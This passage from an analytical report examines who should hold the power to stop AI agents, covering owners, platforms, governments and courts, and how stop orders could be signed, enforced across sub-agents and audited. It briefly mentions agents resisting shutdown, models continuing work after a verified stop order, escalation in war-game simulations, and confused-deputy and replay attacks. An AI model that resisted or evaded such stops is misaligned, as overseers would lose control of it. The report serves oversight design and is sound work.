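| 15% | 1 | 8.5 | 88% |

The owner of a well-tested robot has good grounds to refuse a rival's stop orders, while the owner of an unreliable robot should let even a fairly hostile party stop it. In practice, many owners will think their robots are in the well-tested group.

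These figures also leave out harm to anyone but the owner. Suppose the loss of 50 falls on a patient who is waiting for a blood test. The action is worth 10 to the lunch firm whether or not the patient suffers, so accepting a stop can only make the firm worse off. A loyal robot that was unsure of its owner's wishes would still have no reason to accept the stop, unless the owner cared about the patient or had to pay for the damage. Liability could therefore give owners a reason to accept outside stops that they would otherwise refuse.

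### Choosing a holder

A good holder would give equal weight to the harm from a missed stop and the loss from a false one, but few do. With $H = 50$ and $L = 10$, the right threshold for stopping is a 17 per cent probability of harm. A victim who ignores the owner's losses sets $L$ to zero and acts on any suspicion. An owner who would bear only 5 of the 50 in harm waits until the probability reaches 10/15, or 67 per cent.

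The owner is still the natural first choice to hold this power, because it knows the system and usually has the means to stop it. According to Perez, the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who studies AI agents through agency law, lists termination first among ways to enforce rules on them. Kolt adds that shutdown may be too costly or impractical in high-stakes settings, and that agents may resist it. He also quotes Zittrain's warning that agents could end up like space junk unless a framework specifies who has the authority to turn them off.

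Perez's incident records suggest who stops harmful AI systems in practice. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms and other infrastructure companies made 34. Built-in cut-offs accounted for only 32, though this is probably an undercount because a cut-off that works before anyone gets hurt leaves little to report.

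Whoever holds the power may not use it. A stop was available in 340 of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped. Perez gives a similar example from aviation, where pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach but do so only about 3 per cent of the time. An automatic trigger helps when people are likely to hesitate.

More people can also hold the power when a false stop does little harm. Any passenger can pull a train alarm, for example. One British operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That is annoying, but acceptable in exchange for letting any passenger report a fire. The alarm would have to be restricted to fewer people if pulling it disabled the train for a week.

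### The systems themselves, under a shared rule

Letting the machines decide by a rule is fast, and neither owner has to trust the other's judgement. It works best when both owners care more about reaching a decision than about which decision they reach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the rest follow, because none gains by lying or by not following. Deciding which of two aircraft should climb is close to this case.

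When a system loses something by giving way, it can gain by breaking the rule. The survey describes a test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a pollution limit. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are old, and newer ones may cooperate better. But the survey links the result to one agent taking too much and the others taking more in response, a pattern that doesn't depend on a lack of skill.

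The survey concludes that agents' norms need to be enforceable as well as easy to understand. If the lunch firm's robot can ignore the rule without penalty, the sample firm will soon program its own to do the same. A shared rule is a good way to decide which system yields, but someone outside the two systems has to enforce it. Such a rule is a poor basis for letting one system disable another, because few owners would agree in advance to let a competitor's machine disable theirs.

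### The party under threat

The victim of an attack can act quickly on fresh evidence, but it has the strongest reason to exaggerate. According to the same survey, people tend to judge fairness in their own favour and to assume that the other side's gain is their loss. Both habits make disputes harder to settle. Models trained on human writing may pick them up, so the decision wouldn't necessarily be more impartial if the victim's software made it.

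According to the survey, some willingness to punish helps keep others honest, but vengefulness is a crude way to achieve this, and penalties that do no more damage than necessary are better. For a company under attack, the least damaging response is usually to withdraw access to its own systems, as Hugging Face did. The company should be completely free to do that, but should have no right to disable a stranger's computer.

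### The platform

A platform can stop many agents from one place. Perez sees the same advantage in a European case from 2014, in which a Spanish citizen wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper notice in searches for their name. The court held that search engines must remove such links when data-protection law requires it, even if the newspaper published the notice lawfully. One order to a search engine can limit access to material on many sites, so a claimant doesn't have to pursue each publisher. The drawback is that a private company has to weigh privacy against the public's right to information.

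American courts have not given platforms a general right to exclude software they dislike. In 2000 a federal court temporarily barred a company's crawler from eBay after eBay's own technical blocks had failed. Three years later, California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel against unwanted emails, because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or made them work worse. That distinction would be useful for AI agents too. A platform that can show an agent is slowing or damaging its servers has a stronger case than one that merely doesn't want the agent there.

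Legal questions can also take years to resolve. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which collected public profiles, lasted more than five years. LinkedIn eventually won because its terms of service forbade collecting the profiles. The two companies then settled, so the courts never decided whether LinkedIn had a right to shut hiQ out. Most makers of AI agents could not wait that long to learn whether they may operate.

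Even a court order may fail to restrain a platform that controls how to carry it out. After a judge required Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission on those purchases and showed customers a warning screen that the judge found Apple had designed to deter them. The judge held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case. Similarly, if a court ordered a store to admit a rival's shopping agent, the store could make the agent's purchases so slow that nobody used it.

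A platform should be able to suspend an agent that is doing damage. For longer exclusions, it should have to apply published criteria and accept an independent appeal.

### A neutral operator

An operator that doesn't compete with the systems it controls has little reason to favour one of them. Exchanges are close to neutral in this way, and so is the software that settles conflicts between fleets of hospital robots. A neutral operator can also see both sides of a conflict, which the system being harmed usually can't.

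The authority of whoever holds this power depends on whether others can avoid them. Traders have to send their orders through the exchange, but an AI agent on the internet can often take another route. For example, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website names formed a group to contain Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have left.

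A neutral operator may also understand too little about what it is stopping. An exchange needs to know only prices and orders, but the manager of a general network for agents would have trouble telling data theft from a company's backup. The manager would do best with simple triggers, such as a limit on an agent's requests per minute, and with pauses that end unless someone produces better evidence.

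### Governments

A government can order an AI system stopped without the owner's consent, and it doesn't normally compete with the owner. It can also consider harm to people who have no contract with either side. The main risks are that officials will act too broadly, too slowly or for political reasons.

Several governments could each ground the Boeing 737 MAX in their own airspace. China did so on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator on 12 March. The US regulator, which oversees Boeing, was the last of the main aviation authorities to act, on 13 March. It may have been too close to the manufacturer or waiting for better evidence. Either way, passengers in China and Europe didn't have to depend on its decision. Giving several parties the power to stop something reduces missed stops but makes false stops more common, because any one of them can act alone.

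A government can also underestimate $L$. After the US government suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites one study that estimated a loss of roughly 60,000 jobs. The oil spill itself may have caused some of these losses, but they show that a stop can do harm long after it ends.

Legislators can limit the risk by matching the power to the urgency. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant and has to ask the Secretary of Labor to seek a court order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order when there is no time to sue, but the order lasts for at most 60 days. The second arrangement would suit AI systems better, because an agent can do a great deal of harm in the time it takes to get a court order. Because the regulator's order expires, officials also have to justify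 a longer stop.

The European Union's AI Act divides the power further. The person overseeing a high-risk system, the organisation using it, the company providing it and a public authority can each take some kind of action. Perez objects that the Act specifies whom each must notify, but not how they should act together. Each may then assume that another has stopped the system.

### Courts

A judge can hear both sides, has no stake in the outcome and has to give reasons. These are considerable advantages when the two systems have competing owners. But a court usually acts after the harm, and only if somebody brings a case. Courts are weakest against a catastrophe that unfolds too fast for a judge to review the case. Perez thinks they suit large, systemic harms much better than small harms spread over many victims.

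A court may be quick enough for cases between those extremes. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials would most want to cut an AI system's power when it was moderately dangerous and running on hardware they could identify. Officials could then at least tell a judge which building they meant, whereas an order would have no obvious target if the system had spread to unknown machines.

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person shown in an intimate image without consent can ask a platform to remove it, and the platform must do so within 48 hours, without waiting for a court order. This is sensible where copies spread quickly and the harm to the victim is much greater than the harm of removing a picture by mistake. Disabling a company's AI agent by mistake could do far more harm, so a request alone should justify a pause at most.

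A court is more useful for checking others who hold the power than for using it in an emergency. But before an act that nobody can undo, such as deleting a program from a stranger's computer, it is usually worth waiting for a judge's approval.

### How the power is abused

Each kind of holder can misuse the power, and outsiders can exploit it too. The simplest abuse is a false claim of priority, as when the Colorado driver used an ambulance's signal to turn traffic lights green. Such claims are tempting when they save time and nobody checks them. If a cheat gains 2 units from a false claim and the authorities catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20 units to make cheating unprofitable. Better checking reduces the penalty needed. If the authorities caught half of the false claims, a penalty just above 4 units would be enough.

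In a provoked stop, someone creates the evidence that makes a holder act against an innocent system, as a gang could do by attacking a bank through a competitor's server. Creating such evidence can do more damage than the stop itself. In the example of the 100,000 agents, pausing every flagged agent prevents 4,950 in harm and causes 999 in losses. An attacker who forged about 4,000 more flags would raise the losses to the level of the harm prevented. Beyond that point, a holder who followed the threshold rule would start to ignore the detector, and the real rogue agents would keep running.

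Commercial exclusion is harder to prove because the holder may also have an honest reason, as Amazon may for blocking shopping agents. A holder can also profit without stopping any system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems could coerce others by hacking them to limit their resources or their ability to operate. A platform with a legal right to block agents could put similar pressure on a small developer by hinting that the developer's agent might lose access unless the developer pays a higher fee. If the developer pays, the platform never blocks the agent, so a court has no block to review.

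An overbroad order stops its target and many harmless systems too. Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains cut off about 280 harmless names for each malicious one. Under the threshold rule, the seizure was justified only if blocking a malicious name prevented more than 280 times the harm caused by cutting off a harmless one. People who ask for broad orders seldom have to make this calculation, because the harm falls on bystanders. Requiring them to estimate the number of bystanders affected in advance would expose some of the worst requests.

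If two rival companies' agents could disable each other, each company might strike first for fear that the other would. Suppose that being disabled costs a company 50, while striking first costs it 10 in fines and lost business and prevents the other from striking. Each company should then strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. If each sees a 15 per cent chance that the other is hostile, neither should strike. But each also knows that the other might strike out of fear. If that raises its estimate to 21 per cent, both will strike, even though neither is hostile.

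None of the eight cases involved this kind of conflict. The closest evidence in the survey comes from simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which AI agents controlled eight countries. All five language models they tested escalated in some way, even when the countries started on neutral terms and the agents had peaceful options. However, a war game is very different from a dispute between delivery firms, and the models are now old.

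The survey names two major causes of damaging conflict: uncertainty about what the other side will do and the inability to make a believable promise of peace. A contract with a large penalty for striking first would make such a promise more believable. Good backups would also help by limiting the damage an attack can do. If each company could restore its agents within an hour, and so lost 8 instead of 50 when they were disabled, it would never be worth losing 10 to strike first.

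## How a stop order could be authenticated, carried out and audited

Suppose a supplier equips a bank's branches. Its purchasing agent orders goods from wholesalers and charges them to the bank. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, the bank's monitoring agent detects that the purchasing agent has ordered the same 40 laptops nine times in an hour. The bank can refuse to pay, but the wholesalers may still ship the laptops. The bank's contract with the supplier lets it pause the purchasing agent for up to two hours, so the bank prepares a stop order.

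Companies already have some of what they would need to handle such an order. Other parts exist only in standards, drafts or proposals:

| Step | In use | In a standard or draft | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Accounts, keys and certificates | One identifier per agent | An ID that follows an agent across services |
| Authenticate the order | Signed messages | Signed requests for agents | A common format for stop orders |
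| Carry it out | Ending programs, closing accounts | Revocation messages between companies | Shutdowns that reach other companies' sub-agents |
| Resume | Approval by staff | A fresh permission check after approval | Agreed evidence for lifting a stop |
| Audit | Each company's own logs | Minimum contents for logs | Joint logs and published error rates |

### Finding out whose agent it is

The wholesalers' confirmations show the supplier's name, but not which of its agents placed the orders or whether a thief was using its account. Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password for programs. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it. People also lend agents their own passwords, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell the agent from the person.

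*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each running instance of an AI system, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation. The ID could include the name of the company running the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents the instance has launched.

In one scenario, a faulty agent disrupts several websites. Each site blocks the agent and uses the agent's ID to alert the company running it. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and may shut the agent down. Without the ID, each site could cancel the agent's key, but the agent could still move on to new sites.

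An ID would let the bank ask for one agent to be paused instead of all the supplier's agents. But an attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. If the bank acted on a copied ID, it would pause the wrong agent while the faulty one kept ordering. Chan and colleagues suggest tying each ID cryptographically to what the agent sends, and warn against relying on an ID as the only evidence. They also acknowledge that people who run their own agents may not use IDs, and that a company may ignore complaints.

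Someone also has to be accountable for the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose linking agents to people or companies, as number plates link cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's or company's identity and reveal it only when necessary. They also propose certificates that describe an agent's safeguards, but a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. One study they cite found that websites with a well-known privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

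Standards bodies have started work on identity and authorization for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project in February. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST was still seeking comments in November, as its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI).

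The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more detailed draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The draft combines existing standards so that each agent has one identifier and can prove cryptographically that the identifier belongs to it. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026), a separate proposal, would add an agent's owner and permitted abilities to a type of identity token that many websites already use for logins.

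### What the order contains

At 2:15 the bank signs its order and sends it to the supplier:

| Part | The bank's order | What the supplier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The monitoring agent, acting for the bank | The signature matches a key that the bank hasn't cancelled |
| Target | Purchasing agent 17 and any agents it launched | The agent belongs to the supplier and works for the bank |
| Scope | No new orders charged to the bank | The contract allows the bank to stop this |
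| Reason | Forty laptops ordered nine times in an hour | The supplier's own records show the orders |
| Expiry | 4:15 a.m. | The time hasn't passed and is within the two-hour limit |
| Order number | A number the bank has never used before | The supplier hasn't already processed this order |

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues recommends signed messages that can carry an intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, though it doesn't define a stop order. The unique number prevents a replay attack, in which someone copies a genuine message and sends it again. Without it, an attacker could resend the bank's order at 3:30, just after the supplier had fixed the fault, and pause the agent a second time. Without an expiry time, the attacker could keep doing this for months.

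An ordinary program outside the purchasing agent should make these checks and enforce the result. Ash, the agent in the impostor experiment, accepted a changed display name as proof of identity, and other models kept working after verifying a genuine order. Kasselman and colleagues would bar the language model from holding the agent's keys, so that nobody could trick it into revealing them. The program that holds the keys can then enforce the stop.

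A valid signature proves who sent an order, but the sender may have been deceived. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. For example, a competitor's agent could send the bank's monitoring agent a false warning about the supplier. If the monitoring agent believed the warning, it would issue a stop order with a valid signature.

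The supplier could still discover the mistake by comparing the stated reason with its own records. Since the pause lasts at most two hours, the supplier should usually comply first and dispute the order afterwards. If the order required deleting the agent, the supplier should check the reason before complying.

### Reaching everything the agent started

At 2:20 the supplier's control program accepts the stop order. It blocks new purchases and either completes or cancels any already under way, so that no wholesaler is left with a partial purchase.

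Suppose the purchasing agent has launched one sub-agent to place orders and another, run by a freight company, to book lorries. It has also scheduled another order for 3:00. If the control program stopped only the purchasing agent, both sub-agents would keep running and the 3:00 order would still be placed.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent's shutdown also trigger the shutdown of its sub-agents. As a backup, they suggest limiting how long each agent can run and how many can run at once. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a fuller shutdown procedure for use when testing AI agents. A controller keeps records of related work where the agents can't change them. When it stops an agent, it uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It then looks for anything that could continue or restart, since stopping an agent can trigger further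 activity, for instance if another program automatically restarts agents that crash.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a sub-agent that nobody finds can keep acting. If the control program refuses to renew its credentials, a sub-agent that places nine orders an hour could place up to three more with 15-minute credentials, or up to 216 with credentials that last a day.

Permissions also need to be checked during a task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent agrees to a deal above $10,000 because it checked its limit only at the start.

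The supplier can't stop the freight company's sub-agent directly, but it can tell the company that the sub-agent no longer has permission to act. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, approved three standards for sharing such information. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, they cover the delivery of security alerts, changes to login sessions and changes to accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals* lists Google, IBM and Okta among the companies that had demonstrated products using the standards.

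These messages report that permission has ended, but the recipient still has to act on them. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would require recipients to do so "without undue delay". Products from different companies must also interpret the messages in the same way. In September 2026, the working group for a profile intended to help with this decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

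Stopping the agents doesn't cancel the laptop orders they have already placed. Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before automated deals become final. If the wholesalers allowed two hours, the supplier could cancel the eight duplicates and keep the order it needed.

### Stops in chips and markets

A data centre could instead disconnect the chip on which the agent's model runs. But Chan and colleagues note that one chip may process requests for several instances at once. Disconnecting it could interrupt other customers' agents without stopping the purchasing agent, which the data centre's software could move to another chip.

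Some proposals would build the stop into the chip, which would work only while an outside authority kept renewing its licence. This might be useful against a dangerous model that needed thousands of chips, but it is far too broad for stopping one purchasing agent. Chips already in use would lack the feature, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license chips that were meant to stay off. A fault in the licensing system could also shut down many harmless services.

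Circuit breakers for agent markets would address a different problem, in which many agents make the same mistake at once. Reid and colleagues describe customers' agents that all switch to the cheapest seller. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. A marketplace could slow or pause trading when it detects agents acting in unison. It could also require a short delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

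If a hundred suppliers used the same faulty purchasing software, a wholesale marketplace could detect the surge in laptop orders before any one bank understood it. But agents can also act alike for good reasons, such as buying generators because of a storm. Pausing those purchases would harm people who needed the generators. The marketplace also could not stop agents that bought elsewhere.

### Lifting the stop

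By 3:10 the supplier has found the cause. The wholesalers' confirmations were arriving late, so the agent treated each order as failed and placed it again. The supplier changes the program to check for an existing order before placing another, then tests it with delayed confirmations.

The contract should specify who can lift the stop. If only the bank could, it might keep the agent paused to win a lower price. If only the supplier could, it might restart the agent without fixing it. The contract could let the supplier restart the agent once it has sent the bank the test results, with the pause ending at 4:15 in any case. The bank would have to persuade an independent reviewer to extend the pause.

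A draft from the OpenID Foundation covers a related kind of pause, in which an agent that tries to make a large payment must wait for approval and keeps a reference to the request. After a manager approves, the system checks its rules again before the payment goes through. The bank and supplier could do the same check before the agent resumes, because its permissions may have changed while it was paused. The supplier should also cancel the order scheduled for 3:00, or the agent may try to carry it out as soon as it restarts.

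A gradual restart would limit the damage if the repair failed. Perez notes that Anthropic restored access to its suspended models in stages, based on evidence. The supplier could similarly require a person to approve the agent's first ten orders. This requirement should be temporary because, as NIST warns, people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

### A record that neither company can quietly change

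On Monday the supplier complains that the pause delayed urgent orders. An outside auditor needs the stop order, the evidence the bank had at 2:15, the checks the supplier made, and the time each agent actually stopped. The supplier should therefore save a copy of the purchasing agent's memory and pending tasks before restarting it.

Kasselman and colleagues propose a minimum log that would include the agent's identifier, its principal, the action it requested, the time, and any revocation and its cause. The log would help the auditor establish what happened, but to judge the order, the auditor also needs the bank's original evidence and an estimate of the harm the stop caused. The audit clause in the AI Kill Switch Act covers whether a company complied with an order, but this auditor also has to decide whether the bank should have issued the order.

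Companies can make later changes to a log detectable by linking its entries. If $r_n$ is entry number $n$, the log stores a short fingerprint

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1}),$$

where $H$ is a one-way function. If the supplier later changed entry 5, the fingerprint of that entry and every later one would change too. The supplier could still recalculate them all, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to the bank. The bank would then notice if the supplier rewrote its history.

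Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each company signs the records of its own agents, so it can't later deny having submitted them. An auditor could check whether the records were true by comparing the supplier's record of when it stopped ordering with the wholesalers' records of when orders stopped arriving.

Aviation and finance already have records that don't depend on one party's account. Aircraft broadcast details of their resolution advisories, so receivers on the ground can store copies that neither crew controls. In the United States, exchanges and brokers report share orders to a common database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Agents from different companies usually have no equivalent. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about the same attack, but didn't connect it until they compared their findings.

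### Counting mistakes and practising stops

Auditors can measure false stops by reviewing the orders a bank has issued. If 10 of its 40 orders in a year stopped harmless agents, a quarter were false stops. Missed stops are harder to count because they leave no order to review. Suppose the bank left 20,000 agent sessions alone. An auditor checks 500 of them at random and finds two that the bank should have stopped. That suggests about 80 missed stops, but with only two cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 290.

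Drills are another way to test the stop. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the work that people review and counting how many they catch. The bank and supplier could similarly plant duplicate orders in a test account, measure how long the pause takes and check whether every sub-agent stops. They should sometimes do this without warning staff, preferably at night or at weekends, when a real fault might go unnoticed for longest. They could also delay messages or disconnect a sub-agent to check that the stop still works when other parts of the system fail.

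If the bank had to pay the supplier's losses after each false stop, and itself suffered the harm when it failed to order a needed one, it would have reason to order a stop when it expected more good than harm, and not otherwise. Having to pay much more than the supplier's losses would make it too reluctant to order stops. The contract could set an hourly rate of compensation so that the supplier couldn't exaggerate its losses.

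### Secrecy, privacy and the cost of keeping everything

The supplier needs to know enough about the bank's reasons to challenge a stop order, but an attacker who knew the exact trigger could stay just below it. The bank could disclose the duplicate orders to the supplier and reveal its full detection rules only to the auditor. If it also logged a fingerprint of those rules when it issued the stop order, it couldn't change them afterwards to make the stop order look justified.

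Detailed logs create privacy and security risks. A permanent ID could let companies track an agent's user from one service to another, as cookies do now. Attackers could also use leaked logs to find the agents that handle the most money. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging fingerprints of access tokens instead of the tokens themselves, so that someone who steals the log can't use the tokens. In 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail. An auditor of the bank's order wouldn't normally need such details either.

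Storage costs depend mostly on how much a company records about each action. If it runs 1,000 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, brief entries of 5 kilobytes each would add up to 10 gigabytes a day. If it also kept everything the models read before each action, at perhaps 200 kilobytes per action, it would store another 400 gigabytes a day. It could keep the brief entries for years and delete the full text after 30 days. A stop order would automatically suspend that deletion for the agents involved, including any the company decided not to stop.
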